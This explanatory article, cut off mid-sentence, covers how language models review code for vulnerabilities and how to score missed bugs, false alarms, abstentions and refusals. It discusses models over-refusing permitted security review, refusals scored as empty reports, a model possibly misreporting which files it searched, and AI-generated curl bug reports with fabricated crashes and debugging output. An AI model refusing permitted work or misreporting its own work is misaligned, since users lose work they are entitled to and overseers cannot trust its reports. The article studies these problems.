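# Training language models to report that they found no vulnerability, without refusals or missed bugs

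## What a model can answer when asked to review code, and how its errors are counted

Software companies now use large language models to review source code for security flaws, alongside human engineers and rule-based scanning programs. Most code has no such flaw, so the right answer is often "I looked and found nothing". Models sometimes report flaws that do not exist or miss real ones. They also sometimes refuse to look, since knowledge of a flaw can help an attacker as well as a defender. Training a model to make fewer false reports may also make it report fewer real flaws or refuse more often.

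The flaws in question are vulnerabilities. *Software Vulnerability*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency, defines a vulnerability as a flaw or weakness in code that an attacker could exploit. A program that crashes on a strange input has a bug, but the bug is not a vulnerability if no attacker can ever supply that input.

### What goes in and what comes out

The smallest thing a model can review is a single function, a named block of code that does one job. Researchers long preferred this format. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveyed 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection and found that 88% posed the problem as a yes-or-no question about one function.

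Current products give the model more, which may be a proposed change to a program (a "pull request") along with the rest of the repository, or the whole repository with no hint of where to look. The model can use tools to open and search files, and it chooses its own next step, which makes it an agent. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) tested agents on both tasks at Airbnb, using vulnerabilities the company had already confirmed and fixed. When agents reviewed the pull request that had introduced a flaw, the best of three models, GPT-5.5, found 57% of 40 flaws. When they searched the repository as it stood just before the fix, Sonnet 4.6 did best, finding 69% of 49 flaws.

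A model asked to review code returns a list of findings, which may be empty. Each finding is a claim that a particular piece of code contains a particular vulnerability. In the benchmark from *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), each finding should point to the code and explain what triggers the flaw, which operation becomes unsafe and which security condition breaks. Commercial reports add some fields. For example, Anthropic's Claude Security plugin gives each finding a severity, a confidence and an exploit scenario, and its report has a section on which parts of the code the scan did and did not examine. Two scans of the same code can produce different findings.

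### Four answers to one function

MITRE's *CWE-125*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, illustrates reading outside an array with a short function in the language C. Slightly shortened, it looks like this:

```c
int getValueFromArray(int *array, int len, int index) {
    int value = -1;
    if (index < len) {
        value = array[index];
    }
    return value;
}
```

The function should return the item at position `index`. It checks that the index is not past the end of the array, but not that it is at least zero. With an index of −1, the program reads the memory just before the array, which could contain a password or a key. Changing the check to `if (index >= 0 && index < len)` fixes this.

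A model asked to review this function can give four kinds of answer.

| Answer | What the model might write | When it is the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | "A negative index passes the check and reads memory before the array. The message parser takes this value straight from the network." | An attacker can supply a negative index |
| Null result | "I followed every call to this function and found no vulnerability." | Every caller rules out negative values, or the code already has the repair |
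| Abstention | "A negative index would read before the array, but I can't see the callers, so I can't tell whether an attacker could supply one." | The evidence that would decide the matter is missing |
| Refusal | "I can't help with finding exploitable flaws in software." | The maker's policy rules out the request, whatever the code contains |

A null result means that the model searched the code and found no vulnerability, which does not establish that the code is safe. An abstention means that the model is not confident enough to judge either way. The two are easy to confuse, and usage in the literature varies. Yang and colleagues, for example, use "abstaining" for an empty report, which is a null result as the table defines it.

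Abstention is the honest answer for a model that sees only the function above, and such cases are common. Risse and colleagues examined functions from the most popular research datasets and concluded that for more than 90% of them, nobody could decide whether the function was vulnerable without knowing how the rest of the program calls it. One of their examples divides by a number called `num_splits`. If that number is ever zero the program crashes, but every caller may already check for zero. In *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge 138 functions with confirmed vulnerabilities, and it judged that 99 of them (71.7%) needed evidence from outside the function, most often from another function that it calls. The two figures measure slightly different things, because this model knew what the flaw was and the sample contained no sound functions. *The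 End of Code Review* (2026), which argues for replacing human reviewers with agents, concedes that an unsure human will typically say so, while a model may silently approve the change.

Refusal is a different kind of answer because it depends on the request and on what someone might do with the result, so a model that refuses to review a function would also refuse to review the repaired version. A system other than the reviewing model can also cause a refusal. On Anthropic's Fable models, separate safeguard classifiers screen requests and flag some of them, and Anthropic's coding tool then reruns flagged requests on an Opus model. On some other companies' cloud platforms, a flagged request can end with a refusal message. Over-refusal is when a model refuses something that its maker's policy is meant to allow.

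### Counting the errors

A false alarm is a finding that is wrong. A missed bug is a real vulnerability in the reviewed code that the model did not report. Researchers usually state the two kinds of error through two ratios:

- recall = real vulnerabilities reported ÷ all real vulnerabilities in the code
- precision = findings that are real ÷ all findings

Missed bugs lower recall, and false alarms lower precision. Neither measure has an obvious place for abstentions and refusals, and most scoring schemes count them under other categories. Yang and colleagues, for example, count a task as missed if the agent returns nothing or its run ends in an error. A refusal on vulnerable code is therefore scored the same as a wrong null result. A refusal on sound code isn't penalized, and a model that refused every request would raise no false alarms.

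Measured recall also depends on what a benchmark counts as a detection. Yang and colleagues gave eight current models 265 historical code changes, each of which had introduced a known vulnerability into a large project such as Firefox or OpenSSL. Recall ranged from 32.5% to 78.1%. In 68% of the misses, the model had reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but explained it incorrectly. For example, a nine-line change to the program curl left a pointer to memory that the program later frees. All eight models reported something about that file, but four reported a memory leak, which is a different fault. Scoring only location would have counted these reports as detections. A model can therefore report a problem in the right file and still miss the bug, and training it to report fewer problems would not have changed its recall in such cases.

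Precision is harder to measure than recall. To measure recall, researchers can plant or collect known vulnerabilities and check whether the model reports them. To measure precision, someone also has to investigate the findings that match none of these, because they may still be real. For this reason, Yang and colleagues do not report precision.

### The reporting threshold

A model has some degree of confidence in each finding, whether or not it states that confidence. The reporting threshold is the confidence above which the model reports a finding. A prompt can set the threshold, for example by telling the model to report only what it is more than 80% sure of. A filter can apply a threshold afterwards. Training can also build one in, in which case its exact value may be unknown.

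A model tends to give real vulnerabilities more confidence than sound code, but the two ranges overlap. If the model's skill is fixed, lowering the confidence threshold for reporting a vulnerability increases both recall and the number of false alarms, and raising it reduces both. Recall can rise while false alarms fall only if the model's discrimination improves, meaning that it separates vulnerable from sound code more cleanly, so that the ranges overlap less.

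*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) compared automatic filters for confirming 848 suspected vulnerabilities in add-ons for AI agents, and the more precise filters missed more of the real ones. A simple rule-based filter had 41.9% precision and 99.7% recall. A language model that read a few lines around each suspect line had 60.0% precision and 90.5% recall. A language model that read the whole function had 66.5% precision and 63.5% recall, which is 6.5 points more precision but 27 points less recall. Because these are separate filters, the figures don't show how adjusting one model's threshold would change its precision and recall. The researchers went back to labelling every case by hand.

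The software around a model can have a similar effect. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol in an ordinary coding tool and in OpenAI's Codex Security plugin, on code changes that all contained a vulnerability. With the plugin, recall fell from 55.8% to 47.5% and the number of empty reports rose from 41 to 72. With Anthropic's security harness, by contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 had higher recall and reported more findings. The underlying model stayed the same in each comparison, but prompts and budgets differed, so the threshold is probably not the whole explanation.

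### Why rare flaws make false alarms dominate

How much a false-alarm rate matters depends on how rare vulnerabilities are. Suppose two models review 10,000 functions, of which 20 are vulnerable. The first model finds 90% of the vulnerabilities and wrongly flags 5% of the sound functions. The second finds 50% and wrongly flags 0.1%.

| | Eager model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Real findings | 18 | 10 |
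| False alarms (of 9,980 sound functions) | 499 | about 10 |
| All findings | about 517 | about 20 |
| Precision | about 3.5% | about 50% |
| Missed bugs | 2 | 10 |

A false-alarm rate of 5% sounds modest, yet it buries 18 real findings under 499 wrong ones. In general, if *b* is the share of functions that are vulnerable, *r* the recall and *f* the share of sound functions that the model flags, then

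precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

With *b* at 0.002, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless *f* is tiny. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) measures the same burden and calls it "overhead", the average number of findings that a person examines before confirming one known vulnerability. The overhead is roughly 29 for the eager model and 2 for the cautious one.

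The cautious model is not necessarily better, because it misses ten vulnerabilities where the eager one misses two. A bank and a volunteer project might reasonably choose differently. A third model, with 90% recall and false alarms on 0.18% of sound functions, would beat both, and 18 of its 36 findings would be real. To reach that performance, a model must be better at telling vulnerable functions from sound ones, and adjusting the threshold will help only if it already has that skill.

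Li, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of rarity by testing their trained detector on sets with increasing ratios of sound to vulnerable functions. Its precision was 46.8% at two sound functions per vulnerable one, 18.1% at eight and 11.4% at sixteen, although recall did not fall. The worked example has 499 sound functions per vulnerable one.

Rarity also makes accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, a misleading score. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrimeVul, a dataset whose test set has 695 vulnerable functions and 25,216 sound ones. A program that always answered "not vulnerable" would be 97.3% accurate on it. Several of the small models tested scored about 97% and found almost no vulnerabilities. The paper proposed instead capping false alarms at 0.5% of sound functions and measuring the share of real vulnerabilities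 the model misses. This puts all models at a comparable threshold.

### Patched pairs

A patched pair is the same code before and after a fix, such as the function from MITRE without and with `index >= 0`. The test works because a confirmed vulnerability must exist just before its fix goes in and be gone just after, a fact Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri use to build their dataset. The two versions share nearly all their text, so a model cannot pass by recognising the style of code that tends to have flaws.

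Ding and colleagues test models on pairs of code versions, one vulnerable and one sound, and distinguish four outcomes. The model may judge both versions correctly, call both vulnerable, call both sound, or swap the two labels. A pair counts as a pass only if both answers are correct. A model that flags everything therefore passes no pairs despite having perfect recall, and one that calls everything sound also passes none, with zero recall. Guessing at random on each version would pass 25% of pairs.

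Models score poorly on this measure. In 2025 Ding and colleagues found that GPT-4 did no better than guessing. StarCoder2, a smaller model that they had trained on PrimeVul, called both versions sound in 88.3% of pairs and passed 2.3%. On pairs from the same dataset, Li, Zhang and colleagues report pass rates of 27.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 37.8% for their own small model, which they had trained to look up evidence elsewhere in the program. Opus saw only the function body, and the deciding evidence often lies outside it, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would do with a repository and tools.

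The pair test can also separate a model's ability to tell the two versions apart from its threshold for reporting a vulnerability. Suppose a model has confidence 0.7 that the old version is vulnerable and 0.6 that the repaired one is. It passes at a threshold of 0.65, but labels both versions vulnerable at 0.5 and both sound at 0.8, though its ability to tell them apart is the same throughout. *PatchCon* (2026), a method for training detectors on such pairs, notes that the usual scores don't measure whether a model gives the vulnerable version the higher confidence. A training method that only changed "both vulnerable" to "both sound" would reduce false alarms without teaching the model anything about vulnerabilities.

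Fixing one flaw in a piece of code doesn't guarantee that the rest is free of flaws. MITRE's full example happens to show this. When the check fails, the original function prints an error message containing `array[index]`, so it reads the position it has just rejected. The published repair shows only the new condition. If the message stays the same, a model that reports an out-of-bounds read in the "fixed" version is right, but a careless scorer would mark it wrong. Yang and colleagues pair each of their 265 changes with a repaired version, which they accordingly treat as a control only for the one known flaw.

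### How training changes the answers

Three stages of training are common in this field. In supervised fine-tuning, the model sees requests with good answers and learns to make those answers more probable. Li, Yu and Wang (2026) point out in *From SFT to RL* that the model never sees a bad answer, so it gets no practice in telling valid analysis from flawed analysis, especially when comparing code before and after a small patch. Preference training supplies two answers to each request and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Both methods usually use a fixed set of answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A common version, GRPO, has the model answer the same request several times and compares each reward with the group's average. If all the answers earn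 the same reward, the model learns nothing from that request.

Li, Zhang and colleagues started reinforcement learning on a model that had never learned to use their code-search tools. It never made a tool call during training, so there were no successful calls to reinforce. A model that never answers "I found nothing" would presumably have the same problem, and would need to see examples of that answer before reinforcement learning.

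Any training method makes some answers more likely and others less likely. Rewarding a model for reporting no vulnerability in sound code may teach it to distinguish sound code from vulnerable code better, or may only raise its threshold for reporting a vulnerability. The training could therefore lower recall on vulnerable code, or make the model refuse work that its developer means to allow. Developers can check for missed bugs by measuring recall and by testing the model on pairs of vulnerable and patched code. To check for refusals, they need to count them on permitted requests, separately from reports that list no vulnerabilities.

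## What "I can't find anything" does and does not tell the reader

A model that reports no vulnerability might mean any of several things, and readers should draw different conclusions from each.

"There is no vulnerability" is a claim about the code, and any flaw makes it false, even one that no reviewer could reasonably have noticed. A null result only describes a search, so if the model searched as it described, the result remains true even if someone finds a flaw a week later. An abstention is a claim that the evidence doesn't settle the question, and anyone can refute it by pointing to something in the material that does. A refusal gives no information about the code, so a reader who thought there was a 30% chance of a serious flaw should still think so afterward. If the refusal appears as an empty report, the reader will wrongly think a flaw is less likely.

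Some answer formats don't distinguish between finding nothing after a thorough search and not having enough code to judge. In *VulnLLM-R*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to detect vulnerabilities and had it end each answer with "yes" or "no" and the type of flaw, so "no" has to cover both cases.

### How much a null result is worth

Suppose 300 of 1,000 projects contain a serious flaw. A model reviews them all and correctly reports finding nothing in 90% of the 700 sound projects, which is 630. If its recall is 60%, it also reports finding nothing in 120 of the 300 flawed ones. Of its 750 null results, 120 come from flawed projects, so a null result lowers the chance that a project has a serious flaw from 30% to 16%.

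This is an application of Bayes' rule. If *p* is the chance of a flaw before the review, *r* the recall and *s* the share of sound projects on which the model stays silent, then

chance left after a null result = *p*(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*s*).

| Recall | Null results on flawed projects | Null results on sound projects | Chance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 270 | 630 | 30% |
| 60% | 120 | 630 | 16% |
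| 90% | 30 | 630 | 4.5% |
| 99% | 3 | 630 | 0.5% |

The model in the first row flags a tenth of the flawed projects and a tenth of the sound ones, which is no better than choosing at random. So when it reports no vulnerability, the reader learns nothing about whether the project has one.

Higher recall adds much more to the value of a null result than fewer false alarms do. If the model with 60% recall stopped raising false alarms, the chance that a vulnerability remains after a null result would only fall from 16% to about 15%. If training removed the false alarms by making the model report fewer bugs overall, and recall fell to 40% as a result, that chance would rise to 20%. Users would see fewer false reports, but an empty report would be weaker evidence that the code has no vulnerability.

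The calculation assumes that a model which misses the flaw reports nothing. It may instead report some other problem, so not every missed bug produces a null result. The reader also needs the recall for their own kind of code, which may differ a lot from a published figure. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested review agents on past code changes that had introduced confirmed bugs of all kinds, not only security flaws. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had noticed before the change went in, but only 64.2% of those that people found afterwards. In the example above, the chance that the code has a flaw despite a null report would be 9% with the first figure and 15% with the second. The second is more relevant to code that a person has already reviewed. Performance dropped by up to 25.5%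 on one large company's private code, partly because more of the bugs there depended on knowledge of the rest of the project.

### Two cases where the code shown does not settle the answer

CVE-2025-21982 is a flaw in the Linux kernel. The function `npcm8xx_gpio_fw()` calls `devm_kasprintf()` to create some text, then uses the result without checking that the call succeeded. If memory has run out, a third function further down the chain of calls returns a null pointer, an address that points to nothing, and using it can cause a crash. *VULPO* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models shown only the first function lack the information needed to detect this. One of them, the small open model Qwen3-4B, consistently called the code safe, but recognised the missing check once the prompt included the other two functions.

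Given only the first function, "safe" was unjustified, because nothing in it shows that the call to `devm_kasprintf()` always succeeds. For a model that had no information about `devm_kasprintf()`, "vulnerable" would also have been a guess, and the right answer was to abstain and name the function it needed to see. Li, Yu and colleagues somewhat overstate the case when they treat the caller alone as insufficient for any model. `devm_kasprintf()` is a standard kernel function, and a model that had learned in training that it can return null could have reported the missing check. Even the full context doesn't show whether an attacker could make the memory run out.

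In the second case, the model made the opposite error. Nie and colleagues gave their model a function, `set_interface_var()`, that builds a file path from a template supplied by its caller, checks that the file exists, and then opens it for writing. The model reported a race vulnerability, in which an attacker could redirect the write by replacing the file with a link to another one just after the check. Nie and colleagues count the report as a false alarm because the template probably leads to `/proc/sys/` or `/sys/`, protected directories where ordinary users cannot create links.

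They write "likely" because the function doesn't show them the path either. The right answer was again to abstain, because although the gap between check and use exists, whether anyone can exploit it depends on a template the model hasn't seen. The function's name suggests network settings, so a model might reasonably have added that it leaned towards "safe".

Missing context thus led to a missed bug in one case and a false alarm in the other. A tool for opening the missing functions would have helped. A higher reporting threshold might have prevented the false alarm, but it would not have helped with the missed bug. A second null result from Qwen3-4B would have added almost nothing, because the model made the same mistake consistently. Two null results at 60% recall would cut a 30% chance of a flaw to about 8% only if the model's misses were independent.

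Nie and colleagues knew that many functions in the PrimeVul dataset have this problem. They asked three models, twice each, whether the code supplied was enough to decide each case and which functions were missing. If a model answered even once that the code was not enough, a person checked the case, and the team removed it if it did lack context. This made the remaining labels more reliable, but it also removed the examples for which "I cannot tell" is the right answer.

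### What a useful null result states

Nie and colleagues also print a null result from start to finish. Their agent reviewed a function that sets up the configuration of the web server Nginx. It opened two of the functions called there and checked for use of a null pointer, access outside a block of memory and use of memory already freed. It noted one assumption, that the caller supplies a valid pointer called `cycle`. The final answer leaves all of this out and consists of "no" and "N/A". A more useful answer would be:

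> I read `ngx_core_module_create_conf` and two of the functions it calls. I looked for null-pointer use, out-of-bounds access and use of freed memory, and found none. I did not run the code. I assumed that `cycle` is a valid pointer, and I did not read `ngx_palloc`, which both called functions depend on.

This version lists the code the agent covered, the kinds of flaws it looked for, the tools it used and the assumptions it made. A reader worried about passwords ending up in a log file can see that the agent did not look for that, and a colleague who knows that `cycle` is sometimes invalid can see that the result does not apply.

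The tools matter because each detects only some kinds of flaw. Fuzzing runs a program on many generated inputs and watches for crashes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a web shop that lets one customer open another's invoices keeps running normally. A night of fuzzing without a crash therefore barely changes the chance of such a bug.

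Agents also vary in how much effort they put into a review. Yang, He and colleagues found that half of Claude Opus 5's reviews had ended by turn 35, and half of GPT-5.6 Sol's by turn 17. Both models spent most of their turns reading and searching. Opus ran code in 9.7% of its turns and Sol in 6.9%. Some agents also assumed that misleading comments or descriptions supplied with the code were true, and a null result should disclose that assumption. Because a model can misreport its own search, the surrounding software should take the list of opened files and executed commands from its own logs.

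### Proof that a kind of flaw is absent

Formal verification can support the stronger claim that there is no vulnerability, for some kinds of flaw. Someone first specifies in a formal language what the program must always or never do. A person or a model then writes a proof that the program meets this specification for every permitted input, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step. The proof's author does not have to be trustworthy, because the checker rejects invalid steps.

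Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, started from existing fuzz tests and proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that each proof covers a test program that feeds input into a library, and shows that no input under 64 MB can make that program crash, violate memory safety or fail one of its built-in checks. Within those conditions, the proof leaves no chance of these failures, whereas fuzzing the same program would only cover the inputs the fuzzer tried.

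The proofs hold under fairly narrow conditions. They treat each program as running in a single thread on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of Linux. They don't cover library code that the test programs never reach, and a library that returns a wrong answer without crashing can still pass unless the test checks the answer.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) shows that software can fail in places a proof does not cover. AI agents had written a compression library, lean-zip, and proved that decompressing a compressed file restores the original. The blogger gave a Claude agent the code without the proofs or documentation, because the agent might give up early if it believed the code had no bugs. In 105 million fuzzing runs, the agent found no memory flaw in the library's own code, but it found one in the software that runs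 all Lean programs, which the proof had assumed was correct. It also found that a 156-byte archive could crash the part of lean-zip that reads file headers, about which nobody had proved anything.

A proof can also be valid and establish nothing useful. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an AI system that translated the false step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" (the correct value is 45) into formal language. The system declared *x* to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false step became provable. A security property with an impossible condition would likewise be provable whether or not the code was secure, so someone has to read the specification even if nobody reads the proof.

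Checking what a proof rests on takes less work than reading the proof, but it can still take a lot. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) reports proofs of several security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, including user authentication. Agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that readers have to trust. Most software has no such proof, so the reader has only a search to go by. Category Labs, which is verifying the code of the Monad blockchain, used proof to find a case of undefined behaviour (code for which the language sets no rules) that ordinary review with Claude had missed.

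### Whether readers will take it as a clean bill of health

A busy developer may read a null result as "safe", even if the model words it carefully. The evidence on this is indirect, because the available studies measure how people use an AI's findings, not how they interpret a report that it found nothing.

The closest evidence is an experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024). Twenty-nine professional developers reviewed code, either unaided or starting from a review that ChatGPT had written or seemed to have written. Those who started from a review kept 89% of the issues the model had raised and concentrated on thekinds of places it had flagged. This suggests that the lack of comments on the rest of the code discouraged them from looking there, though the review may simply have drawn their attention to the flagged places. Yang, He and colleagues, summarising what appears to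 be the same experiment, add that the automated reviews did not make the developers more confident, which is some evidence against the worry that a lack of comments reassures readers.

Warnings may not be enough to prevent over-reliance. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) cites a study in which 76 people used a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had rigged to recommend MD5, an insecure method. Neither warnings nor changes to the prompt overcame the participants' reliance on it. The study tested bad advice rather than empty reports, but it gives little reason to expect that a line of caveats will change how people behave.

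Developers are also overconfident without AI. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), none of the participants wrote fully secure code, yet most believed they had. The AI assistant made no significant difference to that belief. Some readers of a null result will therefore have thought the code was safe before the model checked it.

A review can falsely reassure readers even if it never states that no vulnerabilities were found. Amro and Alalfi (2025), in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, found that the tool often missed serious vulnerabilities and commented on style and typing errors instead. Someone reading those comments could easily assume that the tool had also checked security. Current models are much better at finding bugs, but readers can make the same mistake whenever a review omits what it looked for. A review is more informative if it includes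 both what was checked and an explicit statement that nothing was found.

It seems better to let the model report that it found nothing and to change what the software does with that answer. If a review tool shows a green tick or automatically approves a code change after an empty report, it treats "I found none" as "there is none", and few people will read the caveats underneath. Making the model always report something would not solve the problem. One developer interviewed for *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) described being "flooded with false positives" and then missing real issues because people start to ignore the feedback.

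## How often models raise false alarms and how often they miss real bugs

Tools differ widely in how many false alarms they raise and how many real bugs they miss. The first version of *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, January 2026) tested five research systems that combine a language model with conventional program analysis. Of 222 known vulnerabilities, the systems found on average 21% of those in C and C++ code and 34% of those in Java. The researchers also ran the systems on 24 active open-source projects, alongside two rule-based scanners, and spent more than 150 hours reading 385 of the findings. Even for the most accurate tool, about 85% of the findings were false alarms.

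The research systems used older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A later revision of the study added two general coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, and enlarged the set of known vulnerabilities to 265. The agents looked for eight kinds of flaw and had no internet access.

| | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Known C and C++ flaws found (of 110) | 66 (60%) | 65 (59%) |
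| Known Java flaws found (of 155) | 99 (64%) | 127 (82%) |
| Findings on the 24 current projects | 44 | 131 |
| False alarms among those findings | 9 (20%) | 103 (79%) |

Both agents did far better than most of the specialised systems. One of those systems, RepoAudit, found only 2 of the 110 known C and C++ flaws using GPT-5.4, and Codex found 66 using the same model. RepoAudit takes the model through a fixed sequence of prompts, while Codex lets it choose which files to open.

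Claude Code found more of the known flaws than Codex did, but it also raised eleven times as many false alarms on the current projects. A lower reporting threshold seems to explain part of this difference, but it can't explain all of it, because Codex had more real findings on those projects (35 against 28). Codex probably did more checking before reporting, since it made about 32 tool calls per reported finding and Claude Code made about 21.

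These figures could be biased because Codex judged whether each finding was real, including its own. The researchers then checked 621 of its labels by hand and agreed with 94%. Their sample took up to five real and five false findings per tool and project, which should have covered everything Codex reported, so bias towards its own findings probably doesn't explain the gap.

### What caused the errors

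Claude Code's false alarms were mostly misreadings of real code. In 43 of the 103 cases, it treated a harmless operation as dangerous. In 20 it stopped before reaching the code that showed there was no bug, in 19 it overlooked a check or clean-up step, and in 15 it followed a path the program can never take. For example, it reported a memory leak in the Linux function `create_cache`, which can exit early without releasing memory it has reserved. Claude Code did not take into account that the function calling `create_cache` detects the failure and releases the memory.

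Li, Jiang and colleagues classified 5,896 false alarms from across all the tools, using Codex for most of the labelling. They did not need a category for false alarms about code that does not exist.

The missed bugs had a different cause. Codex missed 44 of the known C and C++ flaws and Claude Code missed 45. In 40 of each agent's misses, it either did not recognise what one of the project's own functions does or never examined the place where the program calls it. One missed memory leak involved `nlmsg_new`, a Linux function that reserves memory for a message. Both agents ran text searches for functions of this kind, but the file had more than 17,000 lines and neither picked out `nlmsg_new`.

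When the researchers gave the agents a list of the functions that reserve and release memory, recall on memory leaks rose from 68% to 90% for Codex and from 80% to 96% for Claude Code. The models could recognise most of these leaks once they had the list. Lowering the reporting threshold would not have produced the same gain, because it only adds flaws that a model considered but did not report.

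### Earlier results on precision

In a mid-2025 test of two coding agents, most of the vulnerabilities they reported were false alarms. Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) describes the test. The security team at Semgrep, a company that sells a code scanner, ran both agents on 11 large open-source Python web applications and reviewed more than 400 findings. Claude Code, using Sonnet 4, found 46 real vulnerabilities, which were 14% of its findings. Codex, using o4-mini, found 21, which were 18% of its findings. Results also varied between runs of the same prompt, which produced 3, then 6, then 11 findings on one application.

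The 14% and 18% that Semgrep calls "true positive rates" are precision, although the term often means recall. The test could not measure recall because nobody knew how many vulnerabilities the 11 applications contained.

Between the earlier study and the later one, Codex's precision rose from 18% to 80%, while Claude Code's rose only from 14% to 21%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different programming languages, kinds of flaw and graders, but it suggests that false alarms were still a serious problem for some widely used models in 2026.

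*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (May 2026) tested eight frontier models and found that they raised many false alarms when they could read the source code. When they could only probe a running application, they covered little of it. The source-code test used single functions, which often lack the information needed for a verdict, so it probably overstates the false-alarm rate for an agent with a whole repository. The same team's method also found more than 100 previously unknown vulnerabilities in projects such as Kubernetes.

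### How many known vulnerabilities current models recover

Fewer studies measure recall on whole repositories. The Airbnb study by Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri is among the most realistic, because its vulnerabilities were found through the company's own bug bounty, hired penetration testers and engineers. The models are also less likely to have seen the flaws in training, because the code is Airbnb's own. The samples are small, so the confidence intervals are wide. The best result was 57% on pull requests (95% confidence interval 42% to 72%) and 69% on repositories (56% to 81%).

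Two choices may have raised the scores. The researchers improved the agent's prompt by studying its failures, and they acknowledge that this can fit the prompt too closely to the test cases. They also left out of the pull-request test flaws that took several changes to create, such as when one change adds unsafe code behind a switch and another turns the switch on. An agent that reviews one change at a time would probably find those harder to detect.

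Of the two model families at Airbnb, one was better at working out how an attacker could exploit an oddity in the code. The other read more files and ran more targeted searches, so it found problems the first missed. A model can therefore miss a bug because it never read the relevant code, or because it read the code and did not recognize the danger.

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small, cheap models on 95 vulnerabilities that the security company AISLE, the researchers' employer, had already found with AI. Each model received the files that contained the flaw, typically about 900 lines, which removed most of the searching. The best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 of the 95 over four passes.

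A single pass found about two-thirds of the flaws that the same model found in four passes. In 62% of the cases where a model found a flaw, it missed that flaw in at least one of the four identical passes. Published recall therefore depends on how many passes the researchers allow, and a user who runs only one should expect lower recall than a four-pass test reports.

Recall also varied widely by programming language. Over four passes, the median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript, 63% in PHP and 31% in C. In the earlier example, where 30% of projects have a serious flaw and the model reports nothing on 90% of sound ones, a project with no reported flaw would still have an 8% chance of containing a serious one at the JavaScript recall and a 25% chance at the C recall.

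These flaws had survived years of human review, so they are probably hard to find. But an AI system had found each of them, so the set excludes any that all current AI systems miss. Recall on vulnerabilities in general is therefore probably lower than these figures.

Semgrep again attributes many of the misses to models failing to find the code they need to check. Its *3.5x more true positives* (2026) reports that models working alone miss up to 90% of a web application's endpoints, the addresses at which it accepts requests. Semgrep has an interest in this result because it sells a product that uses conventional analysis to direct the model to endpoints, but the finding fits what Li, Jiang and colleagues saw when they supplied the list of functions.

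### What happened at curl

curl is a free program and library for transferring data over the internet, with more than twenty billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published detailed accounts of the vulnerability reports that the project receives. Most come from outsiders who run a tool and decide what to send in, so the figures reflect the judgement of people as well as models.

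The curl project began paying for reports in 2019. According to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), the programme led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000. The project confirmed more than 15% of submissions as vulnerabilities in earlier years, but fewer than 5% from 2025.

Stenberg blamed this partly on "AI slop", worthless reports that people had generated with a model and sent in unchecked. He also blamed people who exaggerated their findings. In an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) examines one of the AI-generated reports. The function named in the report did not exist. The crash did not happen, and the debugging session that supposedly showed it was made up, down to the contents of the processor's registers.

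curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026 and moved reporting from the platform HackerOne to GitHub. The move to GitHub turned out to be a mistake, as *curl security moves again* (2026) explains, and the project returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards.

After that, the reports became much better and more frequent. By late April the confirmed rate was back at 15–16%. In May, Stenberg wrote that more than one report was arriving each day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and that the quality was higher than ever (quoted in Willison, 2026). Ending the payments may have discouraged some of the worst reporters. But maintainers of many other projects told Stenberg they had seen the same improvement, so better models were probably the main cause.

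Most of the new reports still did not describe vulnerabilities. The project received seven in one week in April and confirmed one, according to Stenberg's weekly email of April 11. Several others that spring turned out to be ordinary bugs or unclear documentation. In June an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, reported 22 issues of varying severity. One of them was a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg's email of June 12.

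Two scans of curl's code with Anthropic's models give a more direct view of what a model reports. In May someone with access to Mythos, then Anthropic's most capable model, scanned about 178,000 lines and sent Stenberg the result. As Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) recounts, the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. In November Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that checks important open-source projects, reported 45 more, which Stenberg goes through in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The curl team judged them as follows:

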